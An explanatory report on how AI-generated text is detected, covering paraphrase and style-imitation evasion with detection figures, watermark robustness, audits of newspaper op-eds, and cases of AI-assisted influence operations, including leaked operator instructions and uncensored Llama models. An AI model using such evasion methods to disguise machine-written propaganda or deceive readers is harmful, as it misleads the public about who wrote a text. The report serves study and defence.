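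Rewording can also make machine text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model raised every detector's AUROC on ChatGPT's answers, apparently because the second model added its own patterns. But heavier rewriting cut one classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. The rewritten texts' scores mostly moved towards the threshold but not as far as typical human scores, so a lower threshold would catch some of the missed texts but flag more human ones.

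People can also hide a text's origin without meaning to. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers, with no attempt to evade detection, lowered trained detectors' accuracy by 12–13 percentage points. A press office that condenses a chatbot's draft might have the same effect.

Machine paraphrasing can also lead detectors to flag text that a person wrote. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human texts and ran them on human texts that a machine had paraphrased. Binoculars flagged 14% and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, while four others flagged 3% or less. These flags are not strictly false positives, since a machine chose much of the wording.

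When a person does the rewording, the prose is human. Desai and colleagues tested stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram correctly classified the prose as human in 96% of them. The researchers also asked chatbots who had come up with the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of the stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The sample was small, apparently about 50 stories. A model's ideas would probably be harder to recognise in op-eds, since a chatbot's case against a tax may be one that many people have already made.

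Desai and colleagues found that having AI paraphrase a person's text only partly hid who had written it, because clues in the subject matter remained.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on content surviving paraphrase. A provider would keep every text its model produces. When an editor submitted an essay, software would look for the most similar stored text and flag the essay if the match was close enough.

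Krishna and colleagues tested a search of 15 million stored model outputs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It found 97.3% of paraphrased passages when the outputs were based on books and 80.4% when they were based on Wikipedia. They argue that the theoretical ceiling does not apply here, because the search works however human the prose sounds. It checks a record of what the model wrote rather than trying to tell two kinds of text apart, which is the task the theorem covers.

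The search would be harder at full scale, since ChatGPT already had about two billion visits a month in 2023. Going from one million stored outputs to 15 million lowered detection by one percentage point on the book passages but by almost ten on the Wikipedia ones. Political opinion may be especially difficult because many users ask for essays on the same few issues, so a human essay making the usual arguments could resemble a stored one. Short comments are also a problem, because the search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it was given only about 20 words.

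A match would not prove that the model wrote the text, either. If a senator pastes in a speech and asks for corrections, the store will contain the model's corrected version, which is nearly the same speech. Models also sometimes reproduce famous texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, and a search for one of these would then wrongly point to the model as the author. Krishna and colleagues suggest also checking the model's training data to catch such cases.

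The largest drawback is the risk to privacy. The store would include drafts that users never published, such as resignation letters and campaign plans. Even if the service answered only yes or no, someone could guess the contents of a confidential statement, submit the guess and learn whether the store held a similar text. Krishna and colleagues propose admitting only trusted users, limiting the number of searches and removing private details. These measures would make snooping harder, but the provider would still hold a record that hackers could steal or a government could demand.

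This drawback would affect all of the provider's users, and the search would still miss text from other providers and from open-weight models run privately. A watermark has the same gaps but doesn't require anyone to keep users' texts.

### Epoch AI's test of style imitation

Epoch AI tested whether commercial detectors recognise machine text written to resemble a particular author. Its human sample had 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, all from before ChatGPT and split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one imitation of every author after seeing samples of that author's work, for a total of 297 imitations. Each model also wrote a plain passage on the same topic as each of its imitations, without the samples, for another 297 passages.

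The table shows the results for the versions of the detectors available in June 2026.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain machine passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed, all genres | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
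| Imitations missed, fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

The plain passages covered the same topics, so the extra misses must come from the imitation. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports an average miss rate of about 13% across the detectors.

Blogs are the closest of the three genres to opinion writing, and Pangram and GPTZero still caught about 95% of the imitations there. With only 99 passages, Pangram's true miss rate for blogs could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, so its small lead over GPTZero could be chance. Originality.ai did clearly worse, missing 19%. Ministerial statements and policy papers may be more like scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter or more of the imitations. One possible reason is that strict conventions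 make a model's usual style harder to detect, but the test did not examine this.

Pangram's miss rate on the imitations also varied by model, from 5% for two models to 20% for the third. Counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections lowers the overall miss rate to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

Epoch AI tested only this kind of imitation and did not combine it with paraphrasing or manual editing. The imitated writers were also well known, so the models had probably seen much more of their writing than the samples. An imitation of an obscure local columnist might be less convincing.

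### Passing as a particular person

An imitation may evade a detector without matching the style of the person it imitates. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, imitate 100 people who had written Amazon reviews of about 700 words.

A neural network represented each text as a point, placing texts by the same writer close together. Two real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was within 0.26 of the real review the model had copied from.

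Most of the models had difficulty meeting this standard, and their texts tended to cluster away from the human ones. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, partly by copying phrases and whole sentences from the sample, far more than people repeat themselves. An investigator who suspects that a senator's op-ed is forged should therefore check it for phrases copied from the senator's earlier op-eds, as well as measure its style.

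The models were better at imitating people whose reviews were all alike, so a columnist with a very consistent style may be easier to impersonate. Gupta and Ishihara had deliberately chosen consistent writers, and the models still generally failed, which makes the result more convincing. Other results are mixed. According to Gupta and Ishihara, Zeng and Nini (2026) found that GPT-4o's imitations did not fool established methods of verifying authorship, while Alperin and colleagues (2025) achieved success rates of up to 78% with more elaborate attacks.

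### Watermarks that follow meaning

A green-list watermark weakens under rewording because each word's colour depends on the word before it. When one word is replaced, both the new word and the word after it are green only as often as chance predicts.

In the earlier example, 65% of the tokens in a 200-token essay are green. If rewording breaks half of the pairs, the expected share falls to 57.5%, or 115 tokens, and z drops from 4.2 to 2.1, well below the usual threshold of 4. Length helps here too, because an 800-token op-ed whose green share fell to the same 57.5% would still score about 4.2.

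Sentence-level watermarks attach the signal to meaning instead. The model drafts many candidates for its next sentence, and software converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A secret key determines which regions of this space of meanings are green, and the software keeps a candidate from a green region. A reworded sentence usually means almost the same thing, so it tends to stay in the same region.

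In early versions, each sentence determined the green region for the next. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this fails when a paraphrase splits or merges sentences, because the detector then checks the wrong region for the following sentence. Its method instead gives each sentence its own part of a secret sequence of 0s and 1s. The detector reads the digits from the text, tries joining or splitting sentences, and looks for the best match with the secret sequence, allowing for gaps.

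At a false-positive rate of 1%, AliMark detected at least 99% of unaltered texts and 29–60% of texts that the two strongest paraphrasers had reworded. An earlier sentence-level method, SemStamp, detected 6–20% of the reworded texts, and the green-list method detected less than 1%.

AliMark tolerates some disruption to sentence order but still depends on it. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by using a single green region for the whole text, so a sentence counts toward detection wherever it appears. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 73–90% of texts after the more thorough of two kinds of rewording, compared with 27–46% for the green-list method and 10–25% for SynthID-Text.

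However, SAMark generates about 47 tokens for every one it keeps, and it caught only 94–99% of unaltered texts, slightly fewer than SynthID-Text. A provider with millions of users would probably hesitate to use that much computation to catch the minority who reword its output. Anthropic and Google now use word-level marks, which take less computation.

If a contributor rewrites a chatbot's draft sentence by sentence and the watermark survives, detecting it indicates that the content came from the chatbot, even though the contributor chose the words. A newspaper that bans AI drafting would probably welcome this, but one that objects only to machine prose might wrongly reject the contributor's essay.

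### Which methods lose most?

The table shows the share of machine texts each method caught before and after disguise. The ranges cover different models and collections of text.

| Method and source | Disguise | Caught before | Caught after | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT (Krishna and colleagues) | Paraphrase | 70% | 5% | 1% |
| Green-list watermark (Krishna and colleagues) | Paraphrase | 100% | 57% | 1% |
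| Search of stored outputs (Krishna and colleagues) | Paraphrase | 100% | 80–97% | 1% |
| SynthID-Text (Huo and colleagues) | Paraphrase | 99–100% | 10–25% | 1% |
| AliMark (Li and colleagues) | Paraphrase | 99–100% | 29–60% | 1% |
| SAMark (Huo and colleagues) | Paraphrase | 94–99% | 73–90% | 1% |
| Pangram (Epoch AI) | Imitation | 100% | 90% | 0 of 495 |
| GPTZero (Epoch AI) | Imitation | 99% | 89% | 0 of 495 |
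| Originality.ai (Epoch AI) | Imitation | 99.7% | 82% | 4% |

SynthID-Text loses the most percentage points, and DetectGPT loses the largest share of its original detections. SAMark and searching stored outputs hold up best against paraphrase. But the rows come from different experiments, and the results depend heavily on how difficult the paraphrasing is. The green-list watermark kept 57% in Krishna and colleagues' test, 27–46% in Huo and colleagues' and almost nothing in Li and colleagues'. SAMark's lead over AliMark may therefore partly reflect an easier test.

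The table's results for the commercial detectors come from tests of imitation, so they don't show how well those detectors handle paraphrase. Their worst result, a miss rate of over 96% on disguised academic texts, is hard to place in the table because the false-positive rate in that test is unclear. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but some of those abstracts may have been written with AI.

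A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for many political uses. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold for watermarks that is about 300 times stricter. At that threshold, the watermarks in the table would have lower detection rates on reworded texts than the figures above.

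## What do detectors find on newspaper opinion pages, and what does a flag prove?

A count of flagged op-eds covers only the AI use that a detector can still recognise, and nobody knows how many opinion contributors disguise their use of a chatbot. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 44,803 opinion articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between August 2022 and September 2025. More than half of the articles were about politics and government. Pangram labelled 0.85% of the full set mixed and 0.11% AI-generated, about 430 articles in all.

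Two of the authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if readers believe that AI writing is common and that Pangram can find it. But the collection includes articles from before ChatGPT, which provide a check that doesn't depend on the company's own figures.

### A rise that errors can't explain

Counting both labels, Pangram flagged 0.1% of the opinion articles from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025. The researchers used the same version throughout, so it should have wrongly flagged human prose at about the same rate, unless people had begun to write like the chatbots they read. Such a change probably explains little of the rise, because Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists, who presumably read chatbot answers too.

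Most of the 219 authors with at least one flagged piece were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest flag rates. These contributors probably also explain the gap between opinion and news. From June to September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces in the three papers but only 0.71% of their other articles. The gap was widest at the Post (5.51% compared with 0.55%) and narrowest at the Times (2.94% compared with 1.80%).

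Albergotti found a higher share in a count of 310 guest essays from the summer of 2026 for the news site Semafor. Pangram labelled 50 of them (16%) wholly or partly AI-written. Twelve of those appeared in the Times and 17 in the Post, which leaves 21 for the Journal. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figure includes staff columnists. Politicians may use AI more than other guests. Abu-Fadel reports that the news site New York Focus ran 43 op-eds by New York politicians through Pangram, which flagged at least some AI text in most of them.

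### How many of the 430 flags are false?

We estimate the number of false flags by multiplying the false-positive rate by the number of human-written articles, which is close to the total of 44,803. The estimate depends heavily on which false-positive rate we use.

| False-positive rate | Source of the rate | Expected false flags | Share of the 430 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram's maker, for news | fewer than 1 | 0.1% |
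| 0.08% | Jabarian and Imas, as the audit cites them | 36 | 8% |
| 0.10% | Op-eds from before ChatGPT | 45 | 10% |
| 1% | Hypothetical | 448 | more than all of them |

The 0.10% false-positive rate is the most relevant because it comes from the same three opinion pages. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 articles from before December 2022, when hardly any contributor could have used a chatbot. (An appendix counts only 4,344 articles for all of 2022, which can't be right if 5,029 appeared before December, but using that count would hardly change the rate.) With only five flags, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.23%, which would mean between 18 and 103 false flags. Even 103 would leave more than 300 articles that a model probably wrote or helped write.

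A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would be useless on this collection, because it would wrongly flag more articles than Pangram flagged in total. It would have flagged about 50 of the articles from before ChatGPT, while Pangram flagged five. Several of the detectors described earlier have false positive rates above 1%.

If the detector wrongly flags 0.10% of human-written articles, about 45 of the survey's 430 flags are false, which leaves about 385. This correction changes none of the survey's main conclusions, but the survey can't show which articles were wrongly flagged.

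The chance that a flag is false also depends on which group of articles it comes from. Pangram flagged 267 of the 7,932 opinion articles from 2025, and at a false positive rate of 0.10%, about eight of those flags, or 3%, would be false. All five flags on articles from before ChatGPT were presumably false. If the same rate applied to the three papers' other articles in the summer of 2025, about one flag in seven would be false, and for veteran columnists at least one in five would be. An accusation against a staff columnist therefore needs more supporting evidence than one against a guest, even if their articles get the same score.

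An average error rate may not fit an individual writer, either. The roughly 430 flagged articles had only 219 known authors, or about two each. Such clusters could come from people who regularly use chatbots or from people whose natural style Pangram tends to misread.

Russell and colleagues warn that their results are not accusations or definitive attributions. Yet their paper lists 18 flagged op-eds by title, with occupations in place of the authors' names, so anyone can identify the authors by looking up the titles. If 3% of flags are false and the 18 are typical, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of those authors is on the list by mistake.

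### A second detector and twelve translations

The researchers compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI-generated. They counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. The detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.764.

GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but it labelled 108 of Pangram's 500 AI-labelled articles human. GPTZero probably missed most of these, because if Pangram were wrong about all 108, its false-positive rate on news would be over 1%, more than ten times its rate on op-eds from before ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that the detectors treat partly machine-written text differently. The test included no op-eds and no articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, and mixed articles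 make up almost nine-tenths of the flags on the opinion pages. How often GPTZero would confirm a typical flagged op-ed is therefore unknown.

The translation test came from a larger part of the audit, which covered 186,507 news articles from 1,528 American newspapers. Pangram flagged 8.0% of the articles in English and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. To test whether machine translation explained the gap, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram's scores fell by 13 percentage points on average, and its classification stayed the same 83.2% of the time. Across all 12 languages, translation removed 493 flags and added 111, so it hides AI use more often than it triggers new flags and probably doesn't explain the 31%.

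The 111 new flags are still a warning. Pangram had judged only 100 of the original articles human-written, so the new flags cover about 9% of those articles' translations, and 28% of the Japanese ones. The flags aren't strictly false, since a machine chose the words. The test only translated articles out of English, so it doesn't show how Pangram would treat a foreign politician's column that a chatbot had translated into English.

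### What "mixed" and "33%" mean

The audit's "mixed" label covers Pangram's verdicts of "mixed", "possibly AI" and "likely AI". It therefore combines articles in which Pangram detected both human and machine passages with articles whose classification was uncertain.

Even when an article has mixed authorship, the label doesn't show who did what. One contributor may have written the whole essay and asked a chatbot to rework two paragraphs, while another may have rewritten most of a chatbot's draft by hand. A third may have quoted a press release without knowing that a chatbot had drafted it. Among news articles with quotations long enough to test, Pangram classified a quotation as AI in 3.4% of the articles it labelled human.

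Pangram divides a text into segments and scores each one, so a score of 33% on a 900-word op-ed could mean that one 300-word passage looks machine-written. It doesn't mean that a chatbot did a third of the research, thinking or writing. By Albergotti's account, Pangram labels a text "AI" if it classifies more than 80% of the text as machine-generated.

The percentage describes how the detector classifies the published wording. An essay could score 100% even if its contributor spent a week on the argument and wrote it out before having a chatbot smooth every sentence. Someone who takes the whole argument from a chatbot and puts it into their own words could score 0%, since Pangram almost always classified stories written that way as human in the test by Desai and colleagues.

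The version of Pangram in the audit also returned a likelihood from 0 to 100% that a text was AI-generated, which is different from the share of the text that is AI-generated. A 70% likelihood leaves doubt about the whole text, while a 70% share can mean that most of the text is almost certainly AI-generated. People who pass around a screenshot may not know which number it shows.

### Four op-eds from 2026

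The table compares four disputed op-eds. In each case it separates Pangram's score from what is known without it.

| Writer and newspaper | Pangram's score | The writer's account | Known without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Druckenmiller, The Wall Street Journal | 100% | Used AI, but it did not write "the whole thing" | A model helped; its share is unknown |
| Santiago Schnell, The Washington Post | 100% | Used ChatGPT to refine arguments and check grammar | A model helped; its share is unknown |
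| Zvezdelina Stankova, The San Francisco Standard | about 33% | Used AI to help edit | A model helped; its share is unknown |
| Jonathan Alpert, The New York Times | over 70% | Used no AI to write it | Nothing that shows AI use |

Druckenmiller's op-ed is the simplest case because he confirmed that he used AI. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* reports that the economist Claudia Sahm posted Pangram's 100% score and that Druckenmiller, when asked, said he now writes everything using AI but had rejected many of its suggestions. The score can't show how much of the wording was his, because a sentence that he wrote and a chatbot polished may look the same as one the chatbot invented.

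Schnell, the Dartmouth provost, also had other work flagged. *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026), in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, reports that the newspaper tested his academic articles and opinion pieces from 2026 and found a median score of 96%. Schnell said he used AI to write more efficiently, and that it was no substitute for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship".

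Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, also told Albergotti that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. Evidence of this bias is strong for several older detectors but weak for Pangram. The objection would matter more if Schnell denied using AI, but he acknowledges using ChatGPT. The dispute is over whether it refined his essay, as he says, or wrote it, as the flag indicates.

Stankova teaches mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and her op-ed argued that the university admits students who can't do middle-school mathematics. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a post about the Pangram result drew close to three million views. Stankova told the student newspaper, The Daily Californian, that AI had helped to edit the piece, and that it took several hundred hours of human work, about 80 of them hers. A 33%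 score is consistent with her account, but a detector can't show whether 80 hours of deliberation went into the piece.

In all three cases the writer confirmed that AI had played some part. These cases can't show how often Pangram is right, because the op-eds became news after somebody suspected them. Also, writers can confirm a correct flag by admitting they used AI, but they can only deny a false one.

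Alpert, the psychotherapist who wrote about family estrangement, did deny using AI. He told Harrison Dupré that he was "fully aware" of the Times' rules, that its editors had taken the essay through several rounds of revision, and that he suspected some of his critics of political motives. The Times did not respond to her request for comment. Alpert's denial alone is weak evidence, because a writer who had used AI would also have reason to deny it.

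Pangram scored Alpert's essays from the 2010s as human, which is evidence against the explanation that a long-standing habit of style causes false flags. But a habit he acquired later could cause false flags on all his recent essays. Essays from 2019 to 2022, just before ChatGPT, would be a better test because his style would have had less time to change on its own. The evidence so far is a flag, a denial and an unexplained difference between old and new essays. That is enough for an editor to ask questions, but it does not establish that Alpert used AI.

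### Drafts, edit histories and older prose

A newspaper can run a detector on the version the contributor sent in, which outsiders can't do. All the public tests used the published text, after editors had revised it, and human editing can move some detectors' scores in either direction. Testing the submitted version would separate the contributor's use of AI from anything that happened later.

If Schnell or Stankova kept the draft that went into the chatbot, anyone could compare it with what came out and count the changed words, which the percentage can't show. The chatbot conversation would be better evidence, because it would show whether the model supplied any of the arguments. Both records exist only if the writer saved them, so a missing draft doesn't prove anything.

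An edit history records how a document grew. Several days of drafting, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, are good evidence that a person composed the essay. A single paste is only weak evidence that a machine wrote it, since many people write in one program and paste into another. Typing out a chatbot's answer by hand can also make it look like the writer's own work.

A writer's earlier prose shows whether the detector tends to flag that person's writing by mistake. Russell and colleagues checked this for ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. Nine of the ten had at least a decade's experience. The researchers collected 20,132 of the reporters' articles, and Pangram flagged almost none of those from before ChatGPT, 15.7% of those from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. With so much earlier writing almost entirely unflagged, a lifelong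 quirk of style is very unlikely to explain the later flags. The reporters were chosen because they had been flagged, so these rates can't be generalized to other reporters. None of the ten disclosed any use of AI, and none replied to the researchers' emails.

Young contributors have no published prose from before ChatGPT, so this comparison is impossible for them. Over time, that will be true of more writers.

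Checking the facts in an op-ed is often more useful to an editor than establishing who wrote it, because an invented quotation is grounds for rejection whether a person or a model invented it. When Russell and colleagues reviewed 200 news articles by hand, they found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the 100 labelled AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 labelled human. Small papers with few editors publish more of the flagged articles, which may explain part of the difference.

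### What the newspapers allow

Whether a flag matters depends on the newspaper's rules. After the Journal defended Druckenmiller, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, asked opinion editors at 24 American newspapers about their rules on AI. According to Abu-Fadel, none of those who answered would accept AI-written op-eds. The table shows whether several newspapers' rules would let a contributor have a chatbot shorten their own draft, as Ricardo Hausmann did for the Financial Times.

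| Newspaper | Rule for outside contributors | Could a chatbot condense the contributor's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | No generative AI to draft, clean up, edit or rephrase | No |
| The Washington Post | Writers confirm that no AI or editing software created or manipulated the text | No |
| Financial Times | No AI in the writing process | No |
| USA Today | Only basic spelling and grammar checks | No |
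| Los Angeles Times | AI for research, but no generated text | Probably not |
| Chicago Tribune | Opinions "crafted and honed by humans" | Probably not |
| The Wall Street Journal | AI allowed | Yes |

Read literally, the Post's rule covers ordinary grammar checkers and the help Schnell described, though the Post has not said he broke it.

The Journal doesn't require contributors to disclose AI use, according to Harrison Dupré's *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (2026). But its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, forbids staff to let AI draft a column or editorial, in a column quoted in Roush's *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2026). Gigot argues that outside contributors are different because they aren't professional writers, and he likens using AI "to streamline an essay" to employing speechwriters, as many politicians and chief executives already do.

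Helen Jung of The Oregonian told Nieman Lab that such ghostwriting makes it hard to justify barring ordinary contributors from using AI to polish their own writing, though she would not let AI produce the argument or the draft. Kennedy makes the same comparison but wants either original writing or full disclosure of who is doing the writing.

Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, questions the ban on condensing one's own work with AI, since Microsoft Word has long flagged people's sentence structures. The comparison is only partly fair, because Word leaves the changes to the writer, whereas a chatbot that cuts an essay by half also selects which points to drop.

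Detectors are much more useful for enforcing some of these rules than others. Under a rule like the Times', a reliable flag on the submitted draft is direct evidence of a breach, although Pangram is designed not to flag light AI editing, which the rule also forbids. No detector that has only the finished text can apply Jung's distinction between polishing and drafting. The Journal asks whether the argument is the author's own, and a Pangram score is not evidence either way. An editor there would learn more by questioning the contributor about the argument.

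Newspapers seldom tell readers about AI use. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged news articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. The conference version of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports five disclosures in 100 articles. The researchers say disclosure is just as rare on the opinion pages but give no count. Some of the flags may be false, and European law would not require a label on most properly edited articles.

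They recommend that newspapers state which uses of AI are forbidden, which must be disclosed and which need no disclosure. They also recommend that contributors sign a statement about AI use when they submit an essay, and suggest that reporters keep a log of how they used AI. If op-ed contributors kept logs too, a writer in Alpert's position would have a record to show, and one in Druckenmiller's could point to the suggestions he had turned down.

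## How have AI-assisted influence operations been identified?

Influence operations are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Investigators may be unable to ask a suspected author for drafts, as an opinion editor can, because the author may not exist. They have relied instead on mistakes in the published text, the behaviour of accounts, and the records of companies whose models the operators used. Writing style has played a smaller part, even in the study that examined it most closely.

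### Instructions left in French news articles

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or slanted news, largely through CopyCop, a network of websites made to look like news outlets. Two organisations exposed its French sites in 2025: VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues then collected 2,646 articles from 84 of the sites. They already knew the sites were deceptive and wanted to find out whether a machine had written the articles and, if so, which one.

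The clearest evidence was text the operators failed to delete. The researchers had a language model read every article and flag "leaks", which were traces of the operators' instructions or of a model's replies to them. It flagged 238 articles (9%) on 50 of the 84 sites.

| Kind of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
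| A claimed identity | 81 | "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
| Stray English | 42 | "But may be que" |

The comments are the best evidence, because a human journalist would have no obvious reason to publish a note about what the "original article" left out. Most of the claimed identities came from one website, and some of the stray English, such as an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from a site's template. The researchers did not check the flags against a human-labelled sample, so the counts are approximate.

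One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a checklist in English in which the model listed ten instructions and noted how it had carried out each one. The instructions included rewriting an existing article in French, removing mentions of other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. A detector could at most have flagged the article as machine-written. The checklist also shows the slant the operators had ordered, which is evidence of deception that a text very rarely contains.

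Only one article contained the full list of instructions, but Icard and colleagues argue that the operators used similar ones throughout. The researchers compared the campaign's articles with 2,385 human-written ones on similar subjects, supplied by the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. On average, 32% of the sentences in a press article contained a quotation, compared with 11% in the campaign's articles, as one would expect if the model had to leave out other media. The campaign's articles were also more negative, especially towards the end. One, for example, blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

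About 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. This much repetition is consistent with an automated system, but a person copying and pasting would produce the same pattern.

The researchers acknowledge a basic weakness in comparing machine-written propaganda from 84 fake outlets with human-written news from 12 real sources. Human propagandists also exaggerate and cite few sources, so the differences may have little to do with machines. A third collection, of French propaganda written before chatbots existed, would help to show whether the differences come from machine authorship or from propaganda. The sample is also incomplete, because the sites were disappearing while the researchers collected them.

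### The rewriting test

Insikt Group had concluded that the operators ran models from Meta's Llama 3 family on their own computers, probably including versions modified not to refuse requests. Icard and colleagues checked this with RAIDAR, a method that assumes a model asked to improve a text will change machine-written prose less than human prose, because machine prose is already close to what the model would write.

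The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections. Each model did this seven times, with instructions such as "Polish this text in French." Software then counted the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the rewrite, and converted it into a score:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

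For example, a model might shorten "The minister has resigned" to "The minister resigned". That deletes four of the 25 characters, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 4/25, or 0.84. A score of 1 would mean the model changed nothing.

If a Llama model wrote the campaign's articles, Llama should change them less than it changes the press articles. The researchers tested the three Llama models Insikt Group considered most likely and four models nobody had suspected.

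| Rewriting model | Suspected beforehand? | Changed the campaign's articles less than the press articles? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and two modified Llama 3 models | Yes | Yes, all three |
| Mistral 7B | No | Yes, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr 7B, built on Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2 7B | No | No clear difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | No, it changed them more |

The Llama results match what Insikt Group's conclusion predicts, but the Mistral result matches the predicted pattern even more closely. The operators may also have used a Mistral model, or Llama and Mistral models may write so similarly that each changes little of the other's prose, in which case the test can't tell which family was responsible. Icard and colleagues lean towards the second explanation in their discussion of the result, although their abstract also suggests that Mistral models were involved.

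As a control, the researchers could have had each model write French articles from the leaked checklist, then checked whether the test identified which model wrote each one. Without that control, other differences between the collections might explain some of the pattern. The press articles were typically longer and contained more quotations, and models may differ in how they edit long or heavily quoted texts.

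The effect was also small. Whether an article came from the campaign or the press explained only about 2% of the variation in articles' average scores, so the test would be nearly useless on a single article. Earlier studies identified a model's family from style much more successfully, but their texts came from known models, which provided examples for training.

The leaks show that the operators used a language model for at least some articles, and the rewriting test provides weak evidence of which one. Some of Storm-1516's other work could be exposed without the leaks or the test. Shandra (2026), in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*, describes a fake copy of a Ukrainian news site that blamed Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk. Researchers tied the copy to Storm-1516 in October 2026. A newspaper whose site has been copied can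 check whether it published the story.

### The International Burke Institute

An AI-text detector would probably have classified as human-written much of the text on the website described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The site belonged to the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. It published academic articles and a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably.

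OpenAI began its investigation with AI-generated social media posts, many of which promoted the institute, and traced them to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. This may have made the posts harder for outsiders to trace, but OpenAI could read the instruction and use it as evidence.

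The website's articles had not come from OpenAI's models. The investigators checked 36 articles that the site linked to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One article on migration apparently came from the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, but the site attributed it to an Australian professor of food science. A detector that labelled the copied articles human would generally have been right, since most were ordinary academic writing. The site misled readers through where the articles appeared and whose names they carried. Searching the web for a few distinctive sentences would have exposed this deception better than any measurement of style.

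A different article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and Germans called a recent government the traffic-light coalition because its three parties' colors were red, yellow and green. An English or German writer is very unlikely to have chosen the word, so OpenAI thinks that somebody drafted the article in a Slavic language and a machine translated it literally. The word is good evidence of the original language, but it doesn't identify the author or the author's employer.

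OpenAI also says that its models did not write the institute's hostile reports on France, Germany and other countries. A provider can search only the records of its own models, so OpenAI cannot rule out that another model wrote them.

The records also did not show who ran the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

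### What ChatGPT's records revealed

Short comments are the hardest texts for a detector, but a provider can sometimes match them word for word to its model's output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to the pro-Russian media network Rybar who generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. An outsider would have seen six short messages from apparently unrelated accounts. OpenAI could connect them because it had the original text, though it couldn't tell how that text had reached the accounts.

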